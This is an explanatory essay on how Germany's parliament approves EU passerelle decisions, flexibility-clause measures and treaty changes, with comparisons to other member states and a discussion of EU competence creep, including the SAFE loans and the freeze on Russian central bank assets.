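Governments have never used a passerelle clause, according to the European Movement, an association that campaigns for closer integration. Any full example therefore has to be hypothetical. Taxation is a realistic subject, since Böttner describes it as the last policy area that relies entirely on unanimity. In January 2019 the European Commission proposed moving it to majority voting in four stages, starting with measures against tax fraud that do not directly affect a state's right to tax. The Commission estimated that the failure to act on EU tax policy because of the unanimity rule costs tens of billions of euros a year.

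Suppose governments want to take the first of those stages. Article 113 of the TFEU lets the Council harmonise indirect taxes such as value added tax (VAT), but only unanimously and after consulting the European Parliament. The proposal would move only rules against VAT fraud to the ordinary legislative procedure. A passerelle decision can be this narrow, and Böttner argues that it could even cover a single law, which governments would first agree unanimously and could later amend by majority.

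Under section 13 of the Act, the German government must tell both chambers as soon as the Council starts preparing a formal initiative, and inform them again when the European Council adopts it. Within two weeks of forwarding the text, the government must explain in detail how the change would affect the treaties and assess whether European integration needs it. It must also say whether Germany needs a statute, and whether that statute requires a two-thirds majority. The deadline can be longer if the assessment is especially extensive, and shorter if the matter is urgent.

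The European Council also notifies every national parliament in the EU. Article 48(7) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* gives each one six months to object, in this case until 1 September. A single objection ends the initiative. In Germany, the Bundesrat could object without the Bundestag, because the only tax matters the Basic Law reserves exclusively for federal legislation are customs duties and fiscal monopolies, and VAT is neither. The treaty refers only to "a national Parliament", so it is open to dispute whether one chamber's objection is enough under EU law.

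If no parliament objects, the European Parliament still has to consent by a majority of its component members. With 720 seats, that means 361 votes in favour, so absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes against. An earlier vote suggests that this majority could be hard to reach, even though the European Parliament has supported using the clauses. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Implementation of "passerelle" clauses in the EU Treaties*, a resolution on using them passed by 347 votes to 241, with 46 abstentions. Including the 71 who did not vote, there were 705 members, so formal consent would have required 353 votes, six more than the resolution received. Attendance would probably be higher for a binding vote, so this result does not predict how one would go.

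Meanwhile, the German bill goes through parliament. If an ordinary majority is enough, the Bundestag can pass it with more yes than no votes, and the Bundesrat can consent with 35 of its 69 votes. If the government or parliament concludes that the step affects the content of the Basic Law, the bill needs the votes of 420 of the Bundestag's 630 members and 46 votes in the Bundesrat, so a governing coalition will usually need support from the opposition.

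The bill must approve this particular draft. If governments then broadened the draft to cover all of VAT, the chancellor would need a new statute. The six-month deadline applies to objections, not to Germany's approval. Once it has passed, the European Council may adopt the decision, but the treaty does not require it to do so at once. If the Bundestag needs until November, the other governments can wait, and they would have good reason to, because the chancellor would have to veto the decision without the statute.

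Finally, the European Council votes. If the German statute is in force, the chancellor may vote yes, and the decision passes if nobody else votes no. The statute does not by itself require the chancellor to vote yes, so the government can still refuse to support the decision if the negotiations go badly.

From then on, ministers in the Council can adopt VAT fraud rules by qualified majority, together with the European Parliament, without a further German statute for each law.

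### How much blocking power Germany would keep

After the switch, Germany would need allies to block such a rule. A qualified majority requires at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, so opponents can block a proposal by keeping it below either threshold. To block it on population, however, at least four states must oppose it. If only three do, the proposal passes even if the other 24 have less than 65% of the population.

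The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the population figures for votes in 2026. Germany has 83.5 million of the EU's 452.2 million people, or 18.47%. To block a proposal on population, opponents must represent slightly more than 158.2 million people, and Germany accounts for a little over half of that. The following cases assume that every other state votes yes.

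| States voting no | Share of EU population | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Germany | 18.5% | Proposal passes |
| Germany, Netherlands, Sweden, Austria, Denmark, Finland | 29.4% | Proposal passes |
| Germany, France | 33.6% | Proposal passes |
| Germany, Italy, Spain | 42.5% | Proposal passes, because only three states oppose it |
| Germany, France, Denmark, Malta | 35.1% | Proposal fails |

Germany could also block a proposal with any twelve other states, whatever their size, because only 14 would then remain in favour.

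A smaller protection is the Ioannina compromise. Böttner explains that it lets a group that falls short of a blocking minority make the Council keep discussing a proposal before it votes. The group needs 55% of the population required for a blocking minority, or 19.25% of the EU's total. Germany is just below that level and would reach it with Croatia's help. The group can delay the vote, but the majority can still hold it in the end.

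Böttner also gives reasons to worry less about majority voting. He cites the Commission's view that a veto lets governments avoid serious negotiation, because they know they can reject whatever they dislike. In practice, around 80% of decisions that could go to a majority vote end in consensus, and the Council has rarely overruled three or more states. These figures don't show that outvoting is harmless, because a minister who expects to lose may join the consensus in return for a small concession.

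Germany would give up less than most of its partners by moving from unanimity to majority voting. Its veto gives it no more power than Malta's, but in a majority vote it would have the largest population share of any state, while Malta would have 0.13%. A Bundestag majority could reasonably approve the switch for that reason. The Act leaves that decision to the members but requires them to make it before Germany loses its veto.

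### Brakes and lawsuits

Approval under sections 2 to 8 covers changes to how the EU makes decisions or to the scope of its powers. Sections 9 and 12 deal with individual laws that the EU proposes or adopts under powers it already has.

Section 9 covers the emergency brake for social security and criminal law. If the Bundestag instructs the German minister by resolution to use it, the minister must ask for the draft to go to the European Council. Where the draft mainly affects the Länder interests mentioned earlier, an instruction from the Bundesrat alone has the same effect. This is clear in the German text but not in the English translation. Von Arnauld and Hufeld describe the minister in this situation as parliament's messenger.

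Section 9 is looser than the judgment, which let the German representative use the brake only on parliament's instructions. The section requires the minister to act when instructed but does not expressly forbid the minister to act without instructions. A government reading the Act alone might think it could use the brake while parliament was deadlocked, but the judgment gives it reason to doubt that.

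The Act gives the parliamentary minority one strong right of its own. If a quarter of the Bundestag's members (currently 158) ask for it, section 12 obliges the Bundestag to bring an action before the Court of Justice for breach of the principle of subsidiarity. Under that principle, the EU should act only where the member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The government must file the action without delay, even if it voted for the law in Brussels, and the Bundestag conducts the case. If a quarter of the members oppose the suit, they can have their view included in the application.

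This is unusual in a statute that otherwise depends on majorities. A governing coalition can pass an approval bill, decline to use the right of rejection and refuse to instruct a minister to use the emergency brake, but it cannot prevent a large enough opposition from going to court. Gröning-von Thüna expected the right to go to court to be much more useful than the subsidiarity objection in section 11, which lets a national parliament complain about a draft law. That procedure normally needs a third of the votes allotted to national parliaments within eight weeks, and even then the EU institutions only have to reconsider the draft and may keep it unchanged.

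Even the lawsuit can only strike down a law. It does not let the Bundestag help write the replacement. Lawyers also disagreed about whether the plaintiffs could argue that the EU had no power to act, or only that it should have left the matter to the member states. The first argument matters more for the problem of growing powers.

Section 13 applies more widely than any of the voting rules because it covers every proposed EU law. The government must send parliament an assessment within two weeks of the proposal's referral to the Bundestag's committees, and no later than the start of discussions in the Council. The assessment must address whether the EU has the power to adopt the law and whether the law is compatible with subsidiarity. When the EU finishes a law, the government must report again on whether it still considers subsidiarity respected.

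The government assesses proposals that it is also negotiating and sometimes wants adopted, so it has little reason to dwell on a doubtful legal basis. Members of the Bundestag get the information early enough to ask questions, but they need their own expertise to know which ones to ask.

### Other national solutions

The British law that the German judges cited, the European Union (Amendment) Act 2008, relied on resolutions. A minister could not vote for a passerelle decision, or "otherwise support" it, until both the House of Commons and the House of Lords had approved a motion on that specific draft. This gave parliament a binding say without requiring a bill. The Act applied the same rule to simplified treaty changes, for which Germany requires a statute, but not to the flexibility clause.

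The European Union Act 2011 went much further. For a long list of subjects, including taxation, a minister who wanted to give up the national veto needed an act of parliament and then a majority in a referendum. In the VAT example, British voters could have stopped the change for the whole EU even after both Houses had approved it. Britain never held a referendum under this law, and parliament repealed it in 2018 as part of the country's withdrawal from the EU.

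The 2011 Act was less strict than the German one about measures under the flexibility clause. It generally required an act of parliament, but a resolution of both Houses was enough in urgent cases, and measures that merely extended or consolidated earlier ones could be exempt. Lawmakers can thus define some minor cases in advance instead of letting the government decide what is minor. The German Act has no comparable exemption, so even a routine renewal needs a full statute.

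Sceptical Czech senators demanded a stricter rule, which the Constitutional Court did not require in its ruling of 26 November 2008. In 2009, parliament changed the rules of procedure of both chambers so that the government needs their prior consent, given by resolution, to passerelle decisions and to the use of the flexibility clause. Czech deputies and senators therefore have much the same power to stop a decision as their German counterparts, with fewer formal steps.

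Austria also chose a resolution but required a larger majority. Article 23i of its constitution allows the Austrian member of the European Council to agree to a decision under the general passerelle clause only if both chambers authorise it. Each chamber must do so by two thirds of the votes cast, with at least half its members present. For a government with an ordinary majority, this can be harder than passing a German statute, because it needs some opposition votes. For a German coalition that controls the Bundestag, the main obstacle is the Bundesrat, unless the two-thirds rule for constitutional changes applies.

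France stayed closest to the treaty. Article 88-7 of its constitution lets parliament object to a switch under the general clause or the one for family law. The National Assembly and the Senate must adopt the same motion, so neither can stop a decision alone. If they disagree or do nothing, the French president may vote yes.

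## How has the approval duty worked in practice?

Since September 2009 German lawmakers have voted several times on small uses of the flexibility clause and on changes to the statute of the EU's investment bank. Under the same Act they have approved one change to the treaties themselves. They have never voted on a passerelle decision, because no proposal has reached that stage, so the rules on giving up a veto, which took up much of the court's reasoning, are still untested.

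### Small uses of the flexibility clause

Daiber (2012), in *The German Bundestag's application of the Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz*, reported that parliament had applied the Act several times in under three years, including "a few times" for the flexibility clause, although few people had expected it to see much use. The Bundestag's statistics on EU documents do not count the resulting statutes separately, but their subjects are easy to trace through the measures that the Council has adopted under Article 352. Germany must have passed a statute approving each measure adopted since the Act took effect, because its minister would otherwise have had to block it.

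Most of these measures are minor, such as work plans for the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and a rule giving legal force to the electronic edition of the EU's official gazette. Kottmann and Wohlfahrt's two examples of absurdly small cases, the citizenship programme and the historical archives, both came up within six years of their article.

It also follows that German lawmakers cannot have refused any measure that the EU went on to adopt. Any refusal would have to be among the proposals that failed, and the best-known of these failed for other reasons. In 2012 the Commission proposed a regulation under Article 352 on the right to strike in cross-border disputes. It responded to the two Court of Justice rulings that had helped prompt the Left Party's court challenge to the Lisbon Treaty, so the Bundestag would have had a serious decision to make. Twelve chambers of national parliaments,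 none of them German, objected that the matter was not one for the EU. The Commission withdrew the proposal before the German approval procedure reached a final vote.

A 2021 bill, available in the Bundestag's document database, is more typical. The EU's Pericles IV programme trains police officers and bank staff to fight euro counterfeiting, with a budget of about €6 million over seven years. The regulation behind it applies only in countries that use the euro. Forgers can work anywhere, so the Council wanted to extend the programme to the other member states, which required the flexibility clause. Under the bill's standard heading for alternatives, the government could name only one: without the statute, the German minister would have to vote against the extension.

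So for a training programme that hardly anyone opposed, members had to choose between passing a full statute and causing a German veto. They had real power but almost nothing to decide. Frequent bills of this kind may even do harm if members come to treat approval statutes as paperwork.

### A bank's lending limit and a treaty change

A statute of December 2024 under section 7 involved more money. The European Investment Bank, which lends for infrastructure and other projects, may have outstanding loans and guarantees worth at most 250% of its capital and reserves. It asked to change the article setting this limit so that it could lend more. The German government sent its bill to the Bundesrat on 8 November. The Bundestag passed it on 19 December and the Bundesrat consented the next day, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Erteilung der Zustimmung nach § 7 Absatz 2* (2024).

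The whole procedure took six weeks. An earlier change to the bank's statute had ended the same way. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Erteilung der Zustimmung nach § 7 Absatz 2* (2019) records that the Bundestag voted on 14 March 2019 and the Bundesrat on 15 March. Although the votes were only a day apart, the Bundesrat's members had already had time with the text, because government bills normally go to the Bundesrat first.

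A more telling example is from 21 November 2024, when the Chancellery had to correct the covering letter to a bill because, through an office oversight, the letter had not mentioned that the bill transferred sovereign powers. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Erteilung der Zustimmung nach § 7 Absatz 2* (2024) contains the correction. The omission did no legal damage, but the transfer of sovereign powers is the only reason such a bill exists.

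The governing coalition had broken up two days before that bill went out, and the remaining minority government needed opposition members to support the bill or at least let it through. It still passed, so some of these statutes succeed because they meet little objection, not just because of party discipline.

The most important approval under the Act came under section 2. In March 2011 the European Council decided to add a paragraph to the treaty so that euro countries could set up a permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism. Peter Huber, then a judge on the Federal Constitutional Court panel that deals with European cases, wrote in *Die Integrationsverantwortung von Bundestag und Bundesregierung* (2017) that this was still the only use of the simplified revision procedure.

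The dispute in Germany was over whether approval needed a simple or a two-thirds majority. The government at first planned an ordinary statute. Daiber also thought a simple majority was enough, as long as the fund could take a form compatible with the Basic Law. Huber reports that the government and parliament eventually treated the change as having constitutional weight and used the two-thirds procedure. Both chambers approved it in June 2012, and it took effect on 1 May 2013, more than two years after the European decision.

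That choice mattered more than the difference between a statute and a resolution, on which the court had spent much effort, because when the government needs the opposition's votes, the opposition can ask for something in return.

### Why governments have left the passerelle clauses alone

In September 2017 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said he wanted the Council to decide important questions about the internal market by qualified majority more often. A member of the Bundestag then asked its research service whether parliament could object. The Bundestag's *Vetorecht der nationalen Parlamente bei Brückenklauseln* (2018) explains that this depends on which bridging clause is used. It adds that lawyers disagree about whether the general clause's safeguards apply to a switch to qualified majority voting in foreign policy.

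The Commission followed up with four papers. In September 2018 it suggested majority voting in foreign policy on sanctions, civilian missions abroad, and EU positions on human rights in international bodies. The tax plan described earlier came in January 2019. Papers on energy and climate policy and on social policy followed in April. The European Council did not turn any of them into a formal initiative, so no six-month period for objections began.

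There is little evidence that the German rule was the main obstacle. If it were, there should be at least one case in which the other governments were ready but a German bill was stuck, and there is none. The foreign policy switch would in any case have required only a resolution. Germany was not reluctant either. In May 2023 it joined eight other states in a group that campaigns for more majority voting in foreign policy.

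The rule may still discourage proposals before anyone makes them. A chancellor who needs a statute and the Bundesrat's consent to it may decide that a tax switch is not worth the trouble. That effect would not appear in the records. But it could hardly explain why the foreign policy proposal failed, since the domestic hurdle was so low in that case.

Approval rules in other countries explain somewhat more, because some were stricter. Britain's 2011 referendum rule was the strictest and made British agreement to majority voting on tax almost unthinkable. Britain left the EU in January 2020, and the other governments still did not use a passerelle clause. The evidence is limited because Austria's two-thirds rule and the Czech requirement of prior consent stayed in force. Still, if national approval rules had been what held governments back, removing the strictest one should have led to at least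 a serious attempt.

A switch needs unanimity among the governments, so any state that wants to keep its veto can use it to block the switch. Ireland and Malta, for example, opposed the tax plan, which was a sensible position for small states with attractive tax rules.

Foreign policy provides better evidence, because the treaty already allows some majority votes there without any passerelle decision. Hoffmeister, in a paper published by the Bundestag, lists the cases:

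- decisions that carry out what the European Council has laid down about the Union's strategic interests and aims
- decisions that go back to a request from the European Council to the EU's foreign policy chief
- decisions that implement an existing EU action or position
- the appointment of special representatives.

Even then, a state can prevent the vote by citing a vital reason of national policy. These votes require no German statute or resolution, yet governments have made little use of them. Since the states prefer consensus even where they may already vote, the need for the Bundestag's approval is unlikely to be what keeps them from extending voting to other areas.

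The one older precedent is from December 2004, when governments used a bridging clause in an earlier treaty to move parts of border and immigration policy to majority voting. The more likely reason for the move is that the treaty had named the field in advance and required the Council to decide after five years, so governments had in effect promised the change when they signed. A defender of the first explanation could still cite this case, because no German approval statute was necessary at the time.

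The recent debate has followed the same pattern. Ursula von der Leyen, Juncker's successor, again called for majority voting in parts of foreign policy in September 2025, after a series of Hungarian vetoes on Russia and Ukraine. That December, governments feared that Hungary would block the renewal of the freeze on Russian central bank assets. Within days, they based the freeze on an emergency economic power that requires only a qualified majority. They did not try to abolish the veto through a passerelle decision, which would have needed Hungary's consent.

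Unwillingness therefore best explains most of the record. The German rule adds a requirement that nobody has yet had to meet, so its supporters cannot claim that it has protected any veto.

### The patent court vote

Parliamentary approval failed most clearly on a treaty outside the Act's list, the agreement creating the Unified Patent Court. The court can settle a patent dispute for all participating EU states in one judgment. Member states concluded the agreement among themselves, but it is closely tied to EU law, and Germany's approval transferred judicial power to the court. Article 23 of the Basic Law therefore applied, as it does when Germany transfers powers to the EU.

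The Bundestag approved the agreement in March 2017. About 35 of its 630 members were in the chamber, and all who voted were in favour. Under the Bundestag's rules, a vote generally stands unless somebody questions whether enough members are present, and nobody did. A patent lawyer from Düsseldorf then filed a constitutional complaint based on the right to vote.

On 13 February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the act of approval void, by five votes to three. The majority held that the agreement changed the Basic Law in substance, so the act had needed the votes of two thirds of all Bundestag members, or 420. It had received at most 35. The three dissenting judges did not think the right to vote entitles citizens to enforce the rules on majorities.

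The court objected to the missing two-thirds majority, not to low attendance. The same 35 members could have passed an ordinary statute, and most approvals under the flexibility clause are ordinary statutes. When few members attend, the statutory approval that the Lisbon judgment requires can amount to a show of hands by a few specialists.

In November 2020 the Bundestag voted again on the unchanged agreement and easily reached a two-thirds majority. Because of the judgment, several hundred members took part in a decision that about 35 had made before, and voters could now find out where their own member stood. The larger vote does not show whether those members examined the agreement more closely the second time.

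### Who checks the government?

Huber, one of the eight judges in the patent case, had written three years earlier that integration responsibility had a mixed record in practice, largely because of how parties work. The majority in the Bundestag put the government into office and wants to keep it there, so it usually has no interest in effectively checking the government's decisions.

Members of the governing parties also have personal reasons not to challenge the government. Its leaders usually control their parties, and party leaders influence who gets to stand for parliament again. Members who oppose the government over an EU proposal may be risking their livelihoods, and those who stay loyal can hope for a post. Ministries also know far more about the negotiations than members do. Checking the government therefore falls to the opposition, which normally lacks the votes to block a proposal.

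Huber had a stake in this question because he helped develop the court's case law on integration responsibility. But his article criticises the Bundestag, which that case law was meant to strengthen, and this makes it more credible than a defence of the Bundestag would have been. Its weakness is that it argues from structure and examples without measuring how often scrutiny fails. Buzogány and Stuchlik (2012), in *Subsidiarity and scrutiny*, reached a compatible result by comparing national parliaments two years after Lisbon. They found much activity but very little change, partly because individual members gain little from working on such questions.

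The debate on CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, is Huber's most useful example. The Bundestag discussed the agreement at length. In a September 2016 motion, the governing parties invoked parliament's integration responsibility and told the government to keep some parts of the agreement from being applied provisionally, before ratification. The only part they named was investment protection. The majority also did not address the risk that committees created by the agreement could make binding decisions against Germany's will. Three weeks later the Federal Constitutional Court singled out that risk and suggested, as a remedy, that the EU governments adopt a unanimous position before each such decision.

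The members could have raised the same point, since they had access to the agreement's text. They had debated whether they liked the agreement but paid much less attention to who could change it later, which is the question integration responsibility is about.

Sheer volume makes this harder. In 2011 alone, EU institutions formally sent the Bundestag about 29,000 documents, according to a report by its administration that Huber cites. The government separately submits the more important ones. Committees receive only those that at least one parliamentary group has asked to discuss, and few go on to the full chamber. The Bundestag's *Unionsvorlagen* (2026), a chapter of its data handbook, gives these figures:

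| Term | EU documents submitted | Reached the full chamber | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1990–1994 | 2,070 | 242 | 11.7% |
| 2005–2009 | 3,950 | 62 | 1.6% |
| 2009–2013 | 4,258 | 129 | 3.0% |
| 2013–2017 | 3,861 | 50 | 1.3% |
| 2017–2021 | 4,001 | 72 | 1.8% |
| 2021–2025 | 3,651 | 37 | 1.0% |

The Bundestag changed its counting method in 2009, so the earlier rows are only roughly comparable with the later ones. The figures also cover all kinds of EU business, and much of the serious work happens in committee. Still, they suggest that plenary attention to EU business rose only temporarily after the Lisbon judgment, in the first term that followed, during the euro crisis.

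Assessments of the Act differ. The first review, by Daiber, was fairly favourable and described members who took up European matters early and treated them much like domestic ones. Five years later, Tischendorf (2017) published a book on integration responsibility whose subtitle refers to the failure of the court's concept. They may disagree partly because they expected different things. The Act has reliably produced votes, but it has not changed the relationship between a government and its own majority.

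The approval duty may have had the useful side effect of making divided coalitions settle their differences. Germany abstains in Brussels so often that diplomats there call an abstention a "German vote", which Huber blames on slow coordination among ministries and coalition partners. Where the Act rules out abstaining, Germany has to vote no if the coalition can't agree.

### Telling control from assent

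A record without refusals could come from a careful parliament as well as from one that approves bills automatically. Governments avoid bringing bills they expect to lose, and a careful parliament would also have approved the training programme and the archives. Telling the two kinds of parliament apart requires other evidence.

The Bundestag can give an opinion on any EU proposal. This is a weaker instrument than approval under the Act, but it may be more valuable for influencing a text before it is final. Wichmann (2012), in *Die Bindungswirkung von Stellungnahmen des Deutschen Bundestages*, contrasts the two. The government may in the end depart from an opinion, but if it cannot get an essential point accepted in negotiations on EU legislation, it must first enter a formal reservation in the Council and seek agreement with the Bundestag.

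Most lawyers think the opinions are politically binding at most, but Wichmann thinks the statute leaves the government little room to depart from them. On either view, an opinion can shape a proposal during negotiations, whereas an approval statute can only accept or reject the result. If the Bundestag gave a specific opinion early and its demands appeared in the text it later approved, that would be good evidence of control. The CETA motion was too vague to serve as such evidence.

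Attendance and recorded votes also matter, though they are easier to arrange for show. The repeat of the patent court vote met any formal standard, and voters could hold members to account for it. It would be stronger evidence of scrutiny if the committee papers showed that somebody had asked what the EU would newly be able to do, and had received an answer from someone other than the ministry that wanted the bill. For a flexibility clause statute, the questions are whether the EU needs to act at all and whether a narrower treaty article would be enough. The Act does not even oblige members to read the assessment that the government must supply under section 13.

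## How much growth of EU power escapes the duty?

The Responsibility for Integration Act requires a parliamentary vote for a list of treaty clauses. EU activity also grows through powers not on the list, and German lawmakers do not vote on that growth. Lawyers call such growth competence creep. In *Competence creep in EU free movement case law*, Vėlyvytė (2023) credits the political scientist Mark Pollack with coining the term in 1994 and the law professor Stephen Weatherill with popularising it ten years later.

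### What counts as creep

In *Competence Creep Revisited*, Garben (2017) builds on Weatherill to describe creep as the EU legislating, or otherwise acting, where member states have not given it a specific competence. On the narrowest reading, only legislation counts, but Garben also includes court judgments, trade agreements, recommendations, loan conditions and agreements that governments conclude outside the EU framework. The wider reading suits the German problem better, because a parliament can lose its say over pensions through a loan condition as well as through a directive.

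A formal treaty amendment is not creep, however much power it transfers, because national parliaments ratify it. Heavy use of a broad power for its evident purpose is not creep either. Parliaments knowingly gave the EU the power to replace differing national rules with common ones so that goods can cross borders, and setting a thousand technical standards for cars would be within that purpose. It would be creep if the EU used the same power to settle a question of health policy, where another treaty article rules out harmonisation.

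Garben considers all these forms of creep lawful under the current interpretation of EU law, because a limit in one treaty article applies only to measures based on that article. The Lisbon judgment provides a more useful test for the German duty, which is whether parliament could have foreseen this use of the power when it approved the treaty.

The main routes differ in who has to agree, and the Act covers only one of them.

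| Route | Example | Who decides at European level | German approval statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility clause | Protection of wild birds | All governments | Required since 2009 |
| Internal market power (Art. 114 TFEU) | Limits on tobacco advertising | Qualified majority of governments, with the European Parliament | Not required |
| Interpretation of the treaties | Limits on the right to strike | Court of Justice | Not required |
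| Soft law | Common degree structure at universities | Governments, by declaration | Not required |
| Loan conditions | Pension and wage reforms in the euro crisis | Lenders and the borrowing government | Not required by the Act |
| Emergency power (Art. 122 TFEU) | Freeze on Russian central bank assets | Qualified majority of governments | Not required |

### The old flexibility clause

The flexibility clause began as Article 235 of the Treaty of Rome and later became Article 308. The Council used it sparingly until 1972. Schäfer (2013), in *Die Flexibilitätsklausel im europäischen Integrationsprozess*, traces its wider use to that year's Paris summit. The leaders wanted common action in fields the treaty did not mention, and they agreed to make the widest possible use of its existing articles, including Article 235.

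Hundreds of measures followed, on subjects including the environment, research, energy, development aid, regional policy and consumer protection. In 1979 the Council used the clause to protect wild birds, although the treaty contained nothing about the environment.

Schäfer describes these measures as a preliminary stage of treaty change. Governments first acted in a field under the flexibility clause and later wrote it into the treaties. The Single European Act of 1986 added articles on the environment, research and regional policy. The Maastricht Treaty added development aid and consumer protection, and the Lisbon Treaty added energy. By the time the Bundestag approved the Single European Act, European environmental law was more than ten years old. Members could confirm the new power, but refusing it would have called a large body of existing law into question.

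Every government had to agree to each of these measures, but national parliaments did not have to. In 2009, the German court ruled that such measures also need the German parliament's approval before Germany can agree to them.

Use of the clause has since fallen sharply. Garben counted around 14 fairly inconspicuous acts based on it between the Lisbon Treaty and 2017, and regards the German statute requirement as a significant constraint. That requirement probably explains only part of the drop, because most of the fields that once depended on the clause had their own treaty articles by then. The EU had therefore largely stopped needing the clause when the court applied its strictest safeguard to it.

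### The internal market power

Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work better. It uses the ordinary legislative procedure, so other member states can outvote Germany.

That happened in 1998, when the EU used the predecessor of Article 114 to ban almost all tobacco advertising. Germany sued, arguing that the ban was health policy in disguise and that the treaty's health article excluded harmonisation. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled the directive because a ban that extended to posters, ashtrays and parasols did too little for trade between member states to count as a market measure. But, as Garben explains, the judges rejected Germany's broader argument, holding that the exclusion in the health article does not stop measures based on other articles from affecting health.

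The EU adopted a narrower directive in 2003, covering advertising in newspapers, on radio and online, and sponsorship of cross-border events. Germany sued again and lost in 2006.

According to Vėlyvytė, the test that emerged from these cases is whether a measure helps remove existing or likely obstacles to free movement, or appreciable distortions of competition. If it does, the EU may rely on Article 114 even when the decisive reason for acting is something else, such as health. In practice, measures pass quite easily. Weatherill (2011), in *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising*, found that almost everyone who later asked the Court to annul harmonising laws failed. The article's subtitle calls the case law a "drafting guide" because lawmakers can learn from it how to justify the next measure.

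The principle of subsidiarity adds little protection here. If the aim is a common rule for the whole market, no state can achieve it alone, so the EU is always better placed to act. Vėlyvytė calls this reasoning circular.

### Judgments, recommendations and loan conditions

The Court of Justice can extend the reach of EU law without any new legislation. In *Bosman* (1995), several governments argued that sport was a national matter and that the treaty's free movement rules did not apply to football transfers. The Court held that the rules did apply because professional football is also an economic activity, and football had to change its transfer system.

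The two strike judgments of December 2007, which the Left Party cited in its case against the Lisbon Treaty, had more serious consequences. The EU treaties exclude pay and the right to strike from the EU's legislative power over working conditions, but the EU Court of Justice held that collective action can unlawfully restrict a company's freedom to do business across borders. The Court's limits on strikes stayed in place when the Commission withdrew its 2012 proposal on the subject.

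Soft law changes national policy without binding anyone. Education ministers created the common sequence of bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees through two declarations with no legal force. States then wrote this structure into their own laws and accreditation rules. The EU has no power to harmonise education, but Garben considers this harmonisation in practice.

Loan conditions can be much harder to refuse than the EU's annual economic recommendations, only a minority of which governments follow. During the financial and euro crises, eight states, including Greece, Ireland and Portugal, signed memoranda in return for loans. The conditions covered health care, education, pensions and wage-setting, which states normally decide for themselves. The borrowing countries' parliaments lost the most control. Germany was a lender, and a separate German law gives the Bundestag a vote on loans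 from the permanent rescue fund.

### The emergency power

The first part of Article 122 lets the Council adopt "the measures appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when supplies such as energy run short. The second lets it give financial help to a state in difficulty because of a natural disaster or an exceptional event beyond its control. In both cases the Commission proposes and the Council decides by qualified majority, without a vote in the European Parliament.

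The power is as old as the European Economic Community. Mańko (2025), in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*, reports that the Council had adopted 137 acts under the original article by 2010, on subjects such as farming, fisheries and energy. The Maastricht version still required unanimity for most purposes. Governments gave up that veto in a later treaty, with the approval of their parliaments, so the switch to majority voting was not an unapproved expansion of power. Parliaments had less reason to expect the scale and variety of the power's later uses.

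*Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) counts five regulations based on the article in roughly the first twelve years after the Lisbon Treaty, six in 2022 and 2023, and two in 2025. During the pandemic, the Council used the article for loans supporting short-time work and for Next Generation EU, a recovery fund of €750 billion in 2018 prices. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council used it to save gas, tax energy companies' windfall profits, organise joint gas purchases, cap gas prices and speed up permits for renewable energy.

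Lawyers disagree about how much the article allows. The Council's legal service argued in 2020 that measures under it must be temporary and may not replace the ordinary financing of EU policies. Merijn Chamon, in a 2023 study for the European Parliament that Mańko quotes, points out that the wording of the first part is not restricted to emergencies, and that the Council has already used it for two permanent frameworks. Mańko notes that these frameworks only come into operation in a crisis. Chamon nevertheless sees a possible "paradigm shift", in which the EU uses crisis measures to pursue an economic policy indirectly.

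The recovery fund was partly subject to German approval, but only because the EU also had to change the rules on its revenue to borrow the money. That decision is on the Act's list, and both German chambers passed the approving statute in March 2021.

### Defence loans

The next large loan programme, Security Action for Europe (SAFE), offers member states up to €150 billion in loans to buy defence equipment. The EU borrows the money and guarantees it with what the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* calls the budget's "headroom", the gap between the revenue the EU may demand from its members and the payments it has planned. Enough headroom already existed, so national parliaments did not have to approve a new revenue decision.

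The Commission proposed SAFE on 19 March 2025 and the Council adopted it on 27 May. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee unanimously decided that Article 122 was the wrong legal basis, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate*. In August the Parliament sued the Council at the Court of Justice.

The Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025) summarises the Parliament's two arguments. The first is that SAFE pursues industrial policy and should therefore rest on Article 173, under which the Parliament would have been an equal legislator. The second is that the Council failed to explain its choice adequately. The Parliament supports the loans themselves and asked the Court to keep them in effect until it rules.

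Eunews reports that the Commission maintains that Article 122 is the "sole and appropriate legal basis". In *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE* (April 2026), Chieze expected the Court to uphold the regulation but warned that emergency procedures were becoming normal. The Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

SAFE is a borderline case. Russia's war created urgency, and large defence purchases strain national budgets. But rebuilding an arms industry takes many years, and the ordinary legislative procedure can move quickly when the institutions agree, as they did on the aim of these loans.

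### The Russian assets

The freeze on the Russian central bank's assets is the clearest example of a move to a less guarded route, because governments had previously used a more guarded one for the same purpose. Since 2022 they had kept the assets frozen through the sanctions regime, which required unanimous renewal every six months. On 12 December 2025 the Council adopted a new regulation under Article 122 by qualified majority, against the votes of Hungary and Slovakia (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

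Because the justification had to be economic, the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) describes the war's economic damage to Europe, including growth 1.9 percentage points below forecast in the median member state in 2022–2023. According to the preamble, if Russia got its money back, it could pay for more sabotage and a longer war, and both would harm the EU's economy. The reasoning is plausible, but almost any serious foreign threat has economic effects. If those effects are enough to justify using Article 122, a majority could use it for many decisions that require unanimity under the treaty's foreign policy chapter.

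*From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) concludes that the asset freeze is still mainly a foreign policy measure and breaches the principle of conferral. Garben notes that some lawyers call it competence creep when the EU uses majority voting where the treaties require unanimity. On that view, the freeze is competence creep even though the EU undoubtedly has the power to freeze assets.

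The regulation calls the freeze temporary but sets no end date. The freeze is to end when Russia has stopped the war, paid reparations and ceased to pose a serious economic risk. Even then, the Commission must propose ending it and a qualified majority must agree, so four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a release. The assets now stay frozen if nobody acts, whereas before December 2025 they would have been released. The Commission's first annual review is due by 31 December 2026.

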